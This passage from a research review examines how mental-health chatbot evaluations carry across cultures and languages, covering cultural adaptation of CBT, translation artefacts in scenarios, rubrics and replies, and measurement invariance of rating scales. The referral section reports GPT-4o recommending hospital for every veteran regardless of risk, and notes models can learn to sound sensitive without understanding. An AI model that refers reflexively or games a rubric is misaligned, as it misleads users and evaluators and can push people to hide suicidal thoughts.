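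Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue*, built a South African chatbot on ideas close to the family rubric. Ubuntu is an African philosophy that places a person's well-being in their relationships with others. The researchers rewrote a set of CBT conversations along these lines and used them to train GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In the rewritten conversations, behavioural activation, which encourages people with depression to take up rewarding activities again, meant reconnecting with family or taking part in community life. The researchers rated the chatbot's use of this technique as satisfactory if the activity it suggested was socially or spiritually meaningful "rather than purely individualistic", so a solitary walk, which many CBT therapists would suggest, would presumably not have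 qualified.

Three South African psychology experts rated samples of the rewritten conversations from 1 to 5. The category that included the Ubuntu changes, simpler English and the removal of clinical terms averaged 3.82, and the added proverbs averaged 3.86. These ratings suggest that local professionals find a relational version of CBT reasonable. They don't show that it is better than the ordinary version, which the experts didn't rate. No clients have tried the chatbot, and one of the three experts had helped write the cases used to test it.

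### Religion

Counsellors often avoid discussing religion unless the client brings it up, so that they don't impose their own beliefs. But a counsellor who ignores a client's faith may overlook the client's main source of strength.

The three experts in South Africa gave the added Bible passages only 2.36 out of 5. One remarked that they would "generally not incorporate religious comments within psychological practice". Forane and colleagues attribute the low rating partly to secular norms that the profession adopted from the West, and argue that spirituality is central to many African communities. They may be right, but the experts all have at least ten years' experience and work at South African universities, so their view is part of local practice too. Their view conflicts with what the researchers believe local clients want, and only the clients could settle the disagreement. The researchers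 suggest making religious content an option that users can turn on.

Religious ideas can also affect how a rater interprets what a user says. *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland spoke of suffering as a normal part of life that comes from God or fate and has to be endured. A rater trained in CBT might take this for hopelessness and expect the reply to challenge it, while another might see resilience and mark down a reply that challenged it. It's hard to say who would be right without knowing more about the person.

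### Referral to professional help

Referral criteria exist because a chatbot can't examine anyone, prescribe medication or send help. They matter most when someone is in immediate danger. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. In one of them, none of 29 commercial chatbot agents responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. None of the 11 studies evaluated chatbots across cultures, so they can't show whether clinicians in Egypt would also be satisfied with a response that US clinicians consider adequate.

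A chatbot can refer users too often. In another of the reviewed studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in a set of test cases, however acute the risk was. It would get full marks on a criterion that only checks for a referral. Unnecessary hospital treatment is costly anywhere, and where a psychiatric admission brings shame on a whole family, users might learn to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot.

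The trial with Albanian speakers shows one way to divide this criterion into a constant duty to respond and crisis-centre addresses that depend on the country. Heim and colleagues made two versions of a self-help programme with different levels of cultural adaptation. Applicants who reported an imminent risk of suicide all got the same message before they could enter either version. It urged them to seek help and listed crisis centres in Switzerland and Germany.

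For milder problems, more kinds of helper are appropriate. Forane and colleagues point out that African communities historically relied on families and traditional healers. A rubric that accepts only referrals to licensed therapists would fail a reply that suggests a lonely widower turn to his church group, even though the group may be closer and more welcome than a therapist.

### How much cultural fit changes outcomes

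The best test of cultural fit compares a therapy adapted to clients' culture with the unadapted version of the same therapy. Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions*, pooled 78 studies with 13,998 participants, but only about ten made this comparison. In those studies, the adapted version outperformed the unadapted one by 0.52 standard deviations, which means that the average client in the adapted version does better than about 70% of clients in the unadapted one.

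That benefit is substantial but probably overestimated. The full set of studies showed signs of publication bias, so disappointing results may be missing. An earlier meta-analysis by Benish, Quintana and Wampold, as reported by Nelson and Cardemil (2015), found an advantage of 0.32 over unadapted therapy. Most of the direct comparisons in the larger analysis also involved ethnic minorities in the United States, whose situation differs from that of a lifelong resident of Jakarta. Hall and colleagues stress that there is no evidence that unadapted therapies fail with diverse groups.

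Wakif, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, found that culturally adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations across trials, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 1.66. The results for depression and post-traumatic stress weren't statistically significant. In 12 of the 16 trials, the comparison group got usual care or was on a waiting list, so much of the benefit may come from CBT itself rather than from its cultural adaptation.

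The bigger difficulty for rubrics is that most adaptations changed how therapy was delivered more than its content. Across 20 trials for depression, *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* found changes mainly to the language, the setting and the person delivering the therapy. A Spanish-speaking therapist at a neighbourhood clinic may well improve results, but that doesn't show whether the therapist should give more advice or involve the parents. The most relevant clue is that Benish and colleagues found larger effects when therapists adapted the explanation of the illness to the client's understanding of it.

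Heim and colleagues tried to test this kind of deeper change. One group of Albanian speakers received a translated programme with surface adjustments. The other received a version with local idioms of distress, an explanation of treatment that took fatalism into account, and an exercise on how getting better could benefit the family or community. Only 18 of the 222 participants completed the final assessment, and only five in one group and six in the other completed three of the five sessions. Because so few people stayed, the trial provides almost no evidence on whether the deeper changes helped.

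Researchers can measure whether counselling seems to fit a culture far more easily than whether it helps people recover. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, took two Swedish CBT exercises, one on facing fears and one on noticing automatic thoughts. They had both AI and a psychologist from Syria translate the exercises into Arabic and adapt them. 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, mostly in Sweden and Denmark, each read two texts without knowing who had produced them.

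For the first text they read, participants gave the AI versions about 18.5 out of 25 for cultural relevance and the psychologist's versions about 16.4. The second text showed no clear difference in relevance, and acceptability was similar throughout. AI therefore did at least as well as this one psychologist on these two exercises. But the readers weren't patients and nobody checked whether the exercises helped them, so a text could score well on relevance because it used familiar expressions, without reducing anyone's anxiety.

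### The case for common standards

Many psychotherapy researchers argue that therapies work mainly through factors they all share, such as empathy and the quality of the working relationship, both of which predict success across types of therapy. If the same holds across cultures, a rubric that measures these factors well should need little adaptation.

This view leaves more room for culture than its summary suggests. Wampold, one of its leading proponents, says therapy helps through an empathic relationship, healthy actions, and the hope that comes from a plausible explanation of the client's distress. What counts as plausible depends on what the client already believes. Wampold also co-authored the meta-analysis that found larger effects when therapists adapted the explanation. The relationship may also need adapting. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people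 from ethnic minority groups* covers 21 trials that changed how therapists related to their clients. In comparisons with other active treatments, the adapted therapies did better by 0.45 standard deviations on average, though results varied widely.

People within a culture differ widely, which is a harder objection to local rubrics. The daughter in the bakery example could want Reply A even if she lived in Seoul, or Reply B even if she lived in Ohio. Even in CEDAR, which aimed to find emotions typical of each language, about four in five text items had a valid minority answer. Hall and colleagues wanted to check whether the benefit of adaptation depends on how far people have adopted the majority culture, but too few studies had recorded this.

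Cultural rules can turn into stereotypes. Suppose a benchmark gives points for involving the family whenever the user is listed as Nigerian. Developers who train for a high score will get a chatbot that brings up the family with every Nigerian user, including a woman whose brother beats her. The South African chatbot already has a similar rule in its instructions, which is to assume, where appropriate, that the user is Christian. Dai and colleagues warn against using CEDAR's answers as rules for profiling individuals. They also suspect that models contain stereotypes tied to particular languages. On image stories in Japanese, Gemma 3 chose the right emotion 30% of the time with Japanese instructions and 44% with English ones, though it may simply follow English instructions better.

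Demetry and colleagues would prefer AI tools to be culturally sensitive rather than culturally specific, because people who share a language differ in politics and religion. In a rubric, a specific criterion might be "encourages the user to respect her father's wishes". A sensitive one might be "finds out who else the decision affects and how much their views matter to her", which works for both the woman in Seoul and the woman in Ohio.

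A benchmark that scores a single reply gives the chatbot no chance to use what it learns from asking, so a lucky guess can look better than a good question. Models may also learn to sound sensitive without understanding much. Demetry and colleagues describe an earlier study in which ChatGPT, instructed to act as a multicultural therapist, reverted to generic answers and validated the user's experience without showing any deeper understanding of it.

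### Which criteria look shared and which look local

Most of the criteria contain a part that should carry over to other cultures and a part that needs local review.

| Criterion | Part that looks widely shared | Part that looks local |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Showing that one has understood the user | Which emotion an event suggests, and whether clinical words are welcome |
| Advice | Understanding the problem before suggesting anything | How soon and how firmly to suggest something |
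| Autonomy and family | Leaving the decision to the user without pressure | How far to explore relatives' needs and bring them into the conversation |
| Religion | Not imposing a belief | Whether to mention faith before the user does |
| Referral | Responding to immediate danger | Whom to contact, and who counts as a suitable helper for milder problems |

Empathy most clearly belongs in the middle column because it predicts success across many kinds of therapy, although this doesn't prove that it does so equally well in every country. Responding to immediate danger belongs there mainly because failing to respond can cause such serious harm. The entries on advice, autonomy and religion are reasonable starting assumptions, but much less evidence supports them.

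In the right-hand column, CEDAR provides direct evidence that the expected emotion can vary between cultures. The case for local standards on advice and family is weaker because it rests on plausible reasoning, three experts' ratings and a trial that almost all participants dropped out of.

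## What translation changes in scenarios, rubrics and replies

Counsellors in Dhaka and Boston may agree on every criterion in a rubric and still score replies differently because one group is using a translation. A translation artefact is a feature of a text, or a difference in its score, that comes from translation rather than from the quality being measured. Artefacts can occur in the user's message, the rubric or the reply, and each affects the score differently. A team that finds lower scores in Bengali therefore needs to know which of these texts were translated, and in which direction.

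### The user's message

A community mental health worker in Bangladesh might see a client who can't sleep, worries constantly and calls the problem *manoshik chap*, usually translated as "tension". According to the University of Toronto's *U of T-led project explores use of AI*, the Bengali term also has economic, social and spiritual meanings, and a model that reduces it to "anxiety" or "depression" can misread the situation. *Manoshik chap* is an idiom of distress, and *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) describes many such expressions in India that have no direct English or clinical equivalent.

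If a benchmark translates the client's message as "I have anxiety", a reply that suggests breathing exercises looks apt, while one that asks about money or a family quarrel seems off topic. The second reply gets the lower score, even though it may better answer what the client wrote.

Figurative language of this kind is hard for machine translation. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), 75 native speakers of 15 languages rated translations by seven models from 0 to 3. References to holidays averaged 2.20, idioms 1.65 and puns 1.45. The models often turned "will you brie mine?" into "be my cheese". The texts were marketing emails, so the figures may not carry over to counselling, but a translation can still read well overall and get the one sentence that shows how the user feels wrong.

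Translation sometimes helps. *Lost without translation* (2025) collected phrases that speakers of Indian languages use for four mood states, including depression and two kinds of mania, and tested whether language models represent phrases for the same mood as similar. The models did this poorly when they worked directly from the Indian languages, and clearly better after the phrases were translated into English or Chinese. A developer whose model reads Hindi badly could therefore reasonably translate messages first. But sorting phrases into four moods is a coarse test, because a translation can preserve the difference between depression and mania and still lose other details, such as whether the person blames debt or divine punishment.

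A model can judge the same text differently after translation, even when the translation has been carefully checked. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B matched English and Chinese versions of social media posts and asked how severe the writer's depression was. GPT-4o underestimated severity for 43 posts only in Chinese and for 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The difference ran in broadly the same direction with another translation system, so the quirks of one system are a less likely explanation. However, the Chinese posts came with Chinese instructions, so the language of the posts may not be the only cause.

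### The rubric

A mistranslated scenario spoils one scenario, whereas a mistranslated criterion affects every reply that raters score with it.

Arabic psychology uses *nafsi* for conditions such as anxiety and depression, and *aqli* for symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations and delusions. English uses "mental" for both. Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi (2025), in *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions*, found ChatGPT-3.5 using *aqli* where it should have used *nafsi*. They collected the replies in September 2023 from a model that is now obsolete, so the finding is historical, but anyone who translates a rubric into Arabic still has to choose between the two words.

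Suppose a criterion reads "recommends mental health support when appropriate" and the translator chooses *aqli* for "mental". Raters who apply it literally might mark down a reply that refers a mildly depressed user to a counsellor, because nothing in the user's message suggests psychosis. Good replies from every model would then lose points. The raters may agree with each other almost perfectly, so inter-rater reliability would not reveal the problem.

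Translation can also change the meaning of the labels on the rating scale. If the translated word for "fair" sounds closer to "poor", raters may choose the next score up for the same reply. Such shifts are hard to spot by reading the translation. Translators of PETS, a questionnaire that asks people how empathetic they find a technology, face the same difficulty.

### The reply

A reply can contain translation artefacts even if nobody has translated it. Al-Otaibi and her colleagues pasted 43 questions from six consultations on an Arabic mental health forum into ChatGPT-3.5, which answered in Arabic. They counted 102 errors, mostly grammar and repetition, and attributed some of the others to literal translation from English. The model called mental health professionals *muhtarif*, a word for "professional" that is awkward in this context. Confusion over the word "mental" also led it to warn,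 wrongly, that suddenly stopping antidepressants could make someone prone to psychosis. The Arabic replies deserve lower scores for these faults.

Translating replies into English before rating them makes the scores misleading. *Aqli* becomes "mental", which reads normally in English. ChatGPT-3.5 also put verbs in the wrong grammatical gender, and that mistake disappears in English. English-speaking raters could therefore give a good score to a reply that a Saudi reader would find clumsy and alarming. Translation can also lower the score of a good reply, for example if a counsellor's polite hesitation in Japanese becomes plain uncertainty in English.

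Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum and had eight models answer translated versions in 12 other languages. They translated the answers into English and compared them with answers the models wrote in English when told to respond as a native speaker of, say, Korean. The translated answers were more formal and concrete, and more attentive to the other person's feelings. Translating the answers could account for some of that difference.

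The researchers also ran a test that avoids this difficulty by having the models choose only between confrontation, disengagement and redirection (for example, through mediation or compromise). Models working in the other languages chose confrontation 28.8% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the English-language "native speakers" and 34.1% for models answering the original questions without a persona. So the recommendations themselves differed, although only by a few percentage points, and the translated questions may have contributed.

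### Round-trip translation and the detection of depression

The cleanest way to isolate the damage from translation is to compare a text with a back-translated version of itself. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, did this with eight sets of online posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai, labelled for depression or suicidal ideation. They machine-translated the posts into English and back, then had seven models classify both versions. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

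Performance generally fell after the round trip. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its score dropped from 0.94 to 0.87 on the Portuguese posts and from 0.84 to 0.77 on the Spanish ones. Although the two drops were equal, translation quality differed widely. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the Portuguese posts scored 0.86 against their originals and the Spanish posts only 0.36.

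Raihan and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that better translations go with smaller drops in performance. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 0.06, regardless of translation quality. Such uniform losses are odd across very different datasets. The Spanish results were the lowest after translation, but they had also been the lowest before it. The study is reasonable evidence that round-trip translation hurts detection, but weak evidence about how much translation quality matters.

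A small drop in a classifier's F1 score after translation doesn't show that the translated messages are good enough for testing counselling replies. The classifier needs only enough clues to choose a label, and a post can still be recognisably suicidal after losing things a counsellor would want, such as its tone or a detail about the writer's mother-in-law.

### The ensemble method of Multilingual KokoroChat

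KokoroChat is a collection of 6,589 Japanese text counselling sessions in which professional and trainee counsellors played both counsellor and client. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (Suzuki, Qi and Inaba, 2026) translated it into English and Chinese by combining several models.

First, three models each translate the whole dialogue, which helps them keep terms and each speaker's style consistent. The models are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 for English, with Qwen-Plus replacing Grok-4 for Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the Japanese original and all three translations. For each utterance, it notes the strengths and weaknesses of each translation and combines the best parts into a new one.

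To test the method, the researchers picked 100 utterances from ten dialogues. Raters saw four preceding turns and chose between the combined translation and one by a single model, for a total of 300 comparisons per language. The English raters were online workers in five English-speaking countries, and the Chinese raters were five native speakers. In both languages, raters clearly preferred the combined translation to those by each individual model.

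The raters never saw the Japanese, so they could judge whether a line sounded natural and suited the conversation, but not whether it was accurate. In one dialogue, the counsellor asks what made the client start to think that people were speaking badly of them. In Qwen-Plus's translation, the counsellor asks when the client started to think this. Some raters preferred the mistranslation because it sounded more natural, although the two questions could take a session in different directions.

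In another example, translation made a tentative reply subtly firmer. A Japanese counsellor tentatively tells a client that they think they can relate, because they too once felt they had no place where they belonged. Gemini's notes include praise for a Chinese candidate with the phrase "I understand a little", which kept the counsellor's modesty, but its final version uses "I can understand your feelings". Raters strongly preferred the final version to all three candidates.

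Suzuki and colleagues argue that in data for training AI counsellors, natural dialogue matters more than strict fidelity. That is sensible for training, but fidelity matters more in a benchmark that compares Japanese and Chinese scores, because otherwise the models are responding to different conversations. No clinician checked whether the translated sessions were still good counselling. The Japanese sessions come with feedback scores from the person who played the client, and anyone who applies these to the English version assumes that translation left the quality unchanged.

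Seven sessions are missing from the English version and 24 from the Chinese because they triggered the models' safety filters. They are a tiny share of the total, but they may well be the ones on the most serious topics.

### Changing a simulated patient's nationality

Simulated patients seem to avoid the need for translation, since a model can write their messages in Bengali from the start. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, tested a simple version of this idea. They began with 12 clinically validated patient profiles in English, whose scores on a standard depression questionnaire ranged from 5 to 40. They added a language and a nationality (American, Chinese, Bangladeshi or Indian) to each profile and changed nothing else.

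GPT-4o-mini, in the role of therapist, interviewed the patients in English, Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi. Five AI judges then compared the interviews two at a time and decided which patient was more depressed. The 12 patients made 66 pairs per language. The table shows how often each judge was right, excluding ties.

| AI judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
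| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language isn't enough, partly because the interviews in other languages seem to lose clinical signals. But the Bengali column suggests that most of the drop has a different cause, probably that the small models read Bengali badly. Two judges identified the more depressed patient in over 90% of the Bengali pairs, which would be impossible if the interviews no longer showed who was worse off. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage because it also played the therapist, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost as well. The Mandarin interviews may have lost a little clarity, since even the two best judges did worse on them. The researchers ran no significance tests and acknowledge that they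 can't fully separate the quality of the interviews from the reliability of the judges.

Ranking patients correctly by severity is a weak test, though. One profile describes a severely depressed woman of 41 who has lived alone since her divorce and belongs to an online support group. The Bangladeshi version keeps all these details. A counsellor in Dhaka might first want to know where her family is and how she came to live alone, but the profile doesn't include this. The model may not fill such gaps convincingly. According to *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), models struggled to reproduce known cultural differences in depression symptoms when prompted in English, and prompting in local languages helped only partly. No clinician or native speaker assessed Xu and Abdullah's interviews, so their realism is unknown.

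### Separating the effects of language and culture

The Bangladeshi patients differed from the American ones in both language and nationality, so either could explain any other difference between the two groups. The same problem arises whenever a team translates a scenario and moves it to another country at the same time.

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) varied language and cultural background separately in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*. In every prompt, a friend says that they can't concentrate and have no energy. The prompt was in English or Chinese and told the model to answer like someone who had grown up in the United States or China. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 100 times with ChatGPT-4o and 100 times with DeepSeek-V3. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

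The averages and differences in the paper imply these results for DeepSeek's likelihood of recommending a therapist:

| Prompt language | American background | Chinese background |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.9 | 67.1 |
| Chinese | 56.2 | 36.0 |

A team with only an English version set in America and a Chinese version set in China would compare 72.9 with 36.0, and could not tell how much of the 37-point gap came from language and how much from background. The full table shows that changing only the language lowers the rating by 17 points for the American background and 31 for the Chinese one. Changing only the background lowers it by 6 points in English and 20 in Chinese. So a team cannot isolate the effect of culture by subtracting a single language effect.

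With ChatGPT-4o, English raised the depression rating by 1.5 points on average, while the American background lowered it by 2.3. The same two-version comparison would show a difference of only 0.8, and the team might conclude that neither language nor background mattered. Both effects are small, but larger ones could cancel out in the same way. Language had a clearer effect on ChatGPT-4o's likelihood of recommending a therapist, which averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese. The assigned background made no significant difference to that likelihood.

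One reason language and culture interact may be that models can access more knowledge about a culture in its own language. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), eight models scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesian culture.

Jia and colleagues' experiment used one short message, so the 100 repetitions show how stable the answers to that message are, not how the models respond to depression in general. DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 every time the prompt was in Chinese, which looks more like a default than a judgement. The "culture" was an instruction in the prompt and may have produced a stereotype. In the Chinese prompts, both the message and the rating questions were translated, so their effects can't be separated. The experiment also doesn't show which rating is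 right, since a friend in Shanghai might have good reasons not to suggest a therapist straight away. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) also varies prompt language and a stated country separately, with newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it studies individualism rather than counselling.

### Four ways to make a second version

Suppose a team wants a Bengali version of this invented message: "I've felt so low since I moved back in with my parents. My therapist says I need to set boundaries."

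Direct translation is the cheapest option, and the multilingual benchmark SPLIT uses machine-translated prompts. Each translated sentence has a counterpart in the original, which makes odd results easier to trace. But a scenario translated into Bengali keeps details such as the user's problem and the fact that they have a therapist, both of which may seem foreign to Bengali-speaking raters.

In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original turns the Bengali back into English, and the team compares the two English texts. This is good at catching missing sentences, lost negations and wrong numbers, and it works even if nobody on the team reads Bengali. Won and Hu automated the procedure. For each question, they generated 32 translations and translated each back into English four times. They picked the five translations whose back-translations were closest to the original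 on average, then kept the most consistent of the five. The chosen translations had an average similarity of 0.928 out of a maximum of 1, ranging from 0.876 for Japanese to 0.976 for Spanish.

A fluent back-translation can still hide a wrong register. Bengali has three words for "you", and one of them, *tui*, is for close friends, small children and people one looks down on. A counsellor who used it with a stranger would be insulting, but it comes back into English as "you". The Arabic *aqli* comes back as "mental", the word the translator started with, so the comparison shows a perfect match. A skilled back-translator may also repair a clumsy phrase by guessing its intended meaning. Choosing translations by how closely their back-translations match the original might make matters worse, because a stiff, literal translation is often easier to reverse than a natural one.

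Back-translation also cannot reveal an implausible situation. "I moved back in with my parents" can come back word for word, but that doesn't show whether an unmarried adult in Dhaka would ever have moved out, or would see moving back as a setback. Won and Hu warn that their own questions may reflect Western assumptions, and a high similarity score doesn't remove those assumptions.

Bilingual clinicians can catch both kinds of problem. They might replace the therapist with an older cousin, and the talk of boundaries with a quarrel over how much of the user's salary she hands over, while keeping her distress equally severe. Their time is expensive, and Demetry and colleagues found that one clinician's version isn't always better than a machine's. Adaptation also makes scores harder to compare, because the quarrel over money may be harder to respond to than the original problem.

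A team writing new scenarios locally starts from what clients in Bangladesh bring to counsellors, and can use *manoshik chap* without translating it. In *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, Hasan, SP and colleagues (2026) take a related approach to improving models' replies, and their team includes people from Bangladesh's National Institute of Mental Health. New scenarios are the best choice for finding out which model serves Bengali speakers well, but they are poor for comparing a model's Bengali and English scores, because the two sets of scenarios may differ in difficulty.

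A team comparing a model's performance in Bengali and English can write half of the scenarios in each language, then translate each half into the other. If the model does worse in Bengali only on the scenarios first written in English, translation is the likely cause. If it does worse in Bengali on both halves, the model may be weaker in Bengali, or the Bengali raters may be stricter.

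## Testing whether a rating scale works the same way in two languages

If raters in one language give lower scores, the replies may be weaker or the raters may be stricter. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, where two groups may differ in what they feel or only in how they answer. They therefore test for measurement invariance, which a scale has when people with the same underlying perception give the same answers on average, whatever their group.

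### Splitting an answer into its parts

The test rests on a simple model of how a person answers one question:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer, such as how strongly someone agrees that a chatbot understood their needs. η (eta) is the perception that the whole scale is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the answer rises when the perception rises by one point. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected answer when the perception is zero. ε (epsilon) is the effect of everything else on this one answer, such as a misread word.

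Suppose a question has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 0.8 in English, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone with a perception of 50 has an expected answer of 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. If the Korean wording is harder to agree with and the intercept is 0, a Korean speaker with the same perception would answer 40. Every Korean answer is then 10 points too low, but the gaps between systems stay the same. A lower loading is worse because it shrinks those gaps. With an intercept of 10 and a loading of 0.5, the Korean answer is 15 points too low for a perception of 50 and 27 points too low for a perception of 90, so good systems are underrated more than bad ones.

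Researchers estimate these numbers from how people's answers to different questions correlate. They fit the model to both groups, then require more of the numbers to be equal across the groups at each step and check whether the model still fits the data.

| Level of invariance | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Only the structure of the scale |
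| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each group, such as one system's lead over another |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average perceptions |

Metric invariance means that the thermometers above have degrees of the same size, and scalar invariance means that they also have the same zero. Researchers need metric invariance to claim that model A leads model B by as much in Korean as in English, and scalar invariance to claim that users find model A worse in Korean than in English.

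A single faulty question can make a scale fail. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the statistical sign of item bias, meaning that people with the same underlying perception answer a question differently depending on their group. To find it, researchers match people from both groups on their answers to the rest of the scale, then compare their answers to the suspect question. A gap that stays the same at every level of satisfaction means the question's intercept differs between groups, while a gap that grows or shrinks with satisfaction means its loading differs. *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties* (Paap, Karel and colleagues, 2022) applied COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires. COSMIN allows DIF of up to 0.02 on McFadden's R², which measures how much knowing a person's group improves the prediction of their answer.

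Two questions in the Arabic version of the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire on how well client and therapist work together, may well have worked differently from the originals. *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance*, a study protocol, reports that they used a word for "problem" that means "defect", and that two native speakers recommended changing it. Clients with a good therapist might well hesitate to agree with a statement about their defects. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis could detect this even if nobody had noticed the word. But the method compares answers to each question among people who answered the other questions similarly, so it would have missed the fault if all twelve questions had been off-putting in the same way.

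### A Chinese version of PETS

*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the scale, known as PETS, at all three levels. The English version has ten statements, each rated on a slider from 0 to 100. Six concern emotional responsiveness ("The system showed interest in me") and four concern understanding and trust ("The system understood my goals").

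The team began with translations by freelancers and AI systems, along with back-translations. Four bilingual experts then wrote their own versions and discussed the statements one by one. They had the most trouble with "The system seemed emotionally intelligent", because their wording meant intelligence expressed through emotion, and four more researchers had to find a better one. A literal translation of "I trusted the system" sounded abrupt, so the Chinese statement is closer to "I developed trust in the system".

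For the item "The system sympathized with me", the experts avoided a Chinese word that often implies pity and chose one that translators consistently translated back as "empathy". This was probably wise, since the scale is about empathy, but it means that Chinese and English speakers respond to slightly different statements.

The Chinese sample consisted of 200 native speakers in mainland China. The English sample came from an earlier study and included 200 people in 20 countries, of whom 167 lived in the European Economic Area. English was presumably a second language for many of them, so the comparison is between people in China and a mostly European group who answered in English.

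Each participant watched a short video of one of four systems, so 50 people per language rated each system. A robot game companion and a voice assistant for work behaved empathetically, while a game app and a notification-based work app did not. None of the four was a counselling system, and participants did not use any of them.

The main measure of fit was the comparative fit index (CFI), for which 1 is perfect. It was .974 at the configural level, .971 at the metric level and .964 at the scalar level. Under a common rule of thumb, a scale passes each step if the CFI falls by no more than .01. The Chinese PETS therefore passed both steps, and Schmidmaier and colleagues conclude that researchers can meaningfully compare scores from the two versions.

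Other measures of fit support this pass less clearly. RMSEA, which measures misfit, stayed slightly above the usual limit of .08 throughout. The stricter chi-square test gives a worse result. Each step added eight constraints, for which an increase in misfit of more than 15.5 is statistically significant. The increase was 17.0 at the metric step and 32.8 at the scalar step. Many researchers prefer the CFI because the chi-square test can flag trivial differences in large samples, but 400 people isn't a huge sample. At least one statement probably has a different intercept in Chinese. The study has no DIF analysis to identify which one, though "sympathized" is an obvious candidate.

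The two parts of the scale, emotional responsiveness and understanding, were also harder to tell apart in Chinese, where they correlated at .94, compared with .85 in English. Separate benchmark scores for the two would give almost the same information twice in Chinese.

### A smaller distance between good and bad systems

These are the median ratings for emotional responsiveness:

| System | English | Chinese |
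|---|---|---|
| Game companion (empathic) | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Game app (not empathic) | 17.9 | 58.4 |
| Work companion (empathic) | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Work app (not empathic) | 7.4 | 59.5 |

The empathic systems got similar ratings in both languages. With 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed small differences, and Schmidmaier and colleagues call the evidence for equality tentative. Chinese participants rated the other two systems much higher than English-language participants did, by about 40 points for the game app and 52 points for the work app.

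The game companion leads the game app by 63 points in English and 18 in Chinese. For the two work systems, the lead falls from 62 points in English to 17 in Chinese.

Suppose a developer improves the game app enough to close half its gap with the companion. Its rating rises by about 32 points in English but only 9 in Chinese, so the developer may conclude that the improvement hardly works for Chinese users. If individual ratings vary equally in both languages, a study would also need about 13 times as many Chinese participants to detect the gain with the same confidence. A fixed pass mark of 50 points would also be misleading, because both apps would fail in English and pass in Chinese.

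Chinese participants' ratings differed less between the systems, and Schmidmaier and colleagues offer three possible explanations. They don't conclude that these participants really saw less difference, even though the scale passed the invariance test.

### Response style, recruitment or culture

Chinese participants may be reluctant to give very low ratings. Guo and Spina (2019) found in *Cross-cultural variations in extreme rejecting and extreme affirming response styles* that Chinese respondents gave fewer extreme rejecting answers than British ones, while the two groups didn't differ in extreme agreement. They argue that people treat a survey as an interaction with the researcher, and that flat rejection could disturb the harmony of that relationship. This fits the PETS pattern, in which only the low ratings differ.

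A tendency to avoid the ends of the slider explains the size of the gap less well. Someone with that tendency who finds the work app cold might choose 20 or 30. The Chinese median was 59.5, so more than half of the Chinese participants were on the agreeing side of the midpoint when asked whether a notification app was emotionally responsive. A general habit of agreeing with statements could take them past the midpoint, but it should also have raised their ratings of the companions, which were only at 76 and could have gone higher.

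Recruitment could matter too. The English-language participants came from Prolific, a platform for research volunteers, and the Chinese ones came from dataSpring, a commercial panel, because Prolific had too few people in mainland China. If the Chinese panel had more careless members, their answers would make differences between the systems harder to detect. But random slider positions average about 50, and mixing them with honest ratings near 7 could not produce a median of 59.5. People who set every slider to about 60 could produce it. Because all ten statements are positive, their answers would not look contradictory and would make the scale seem more reliable. Participants had to write a summary of the video, which should have caught some of these people. The panels may also differ in ways unrelated to carelessness, such as how much their members like new technology.

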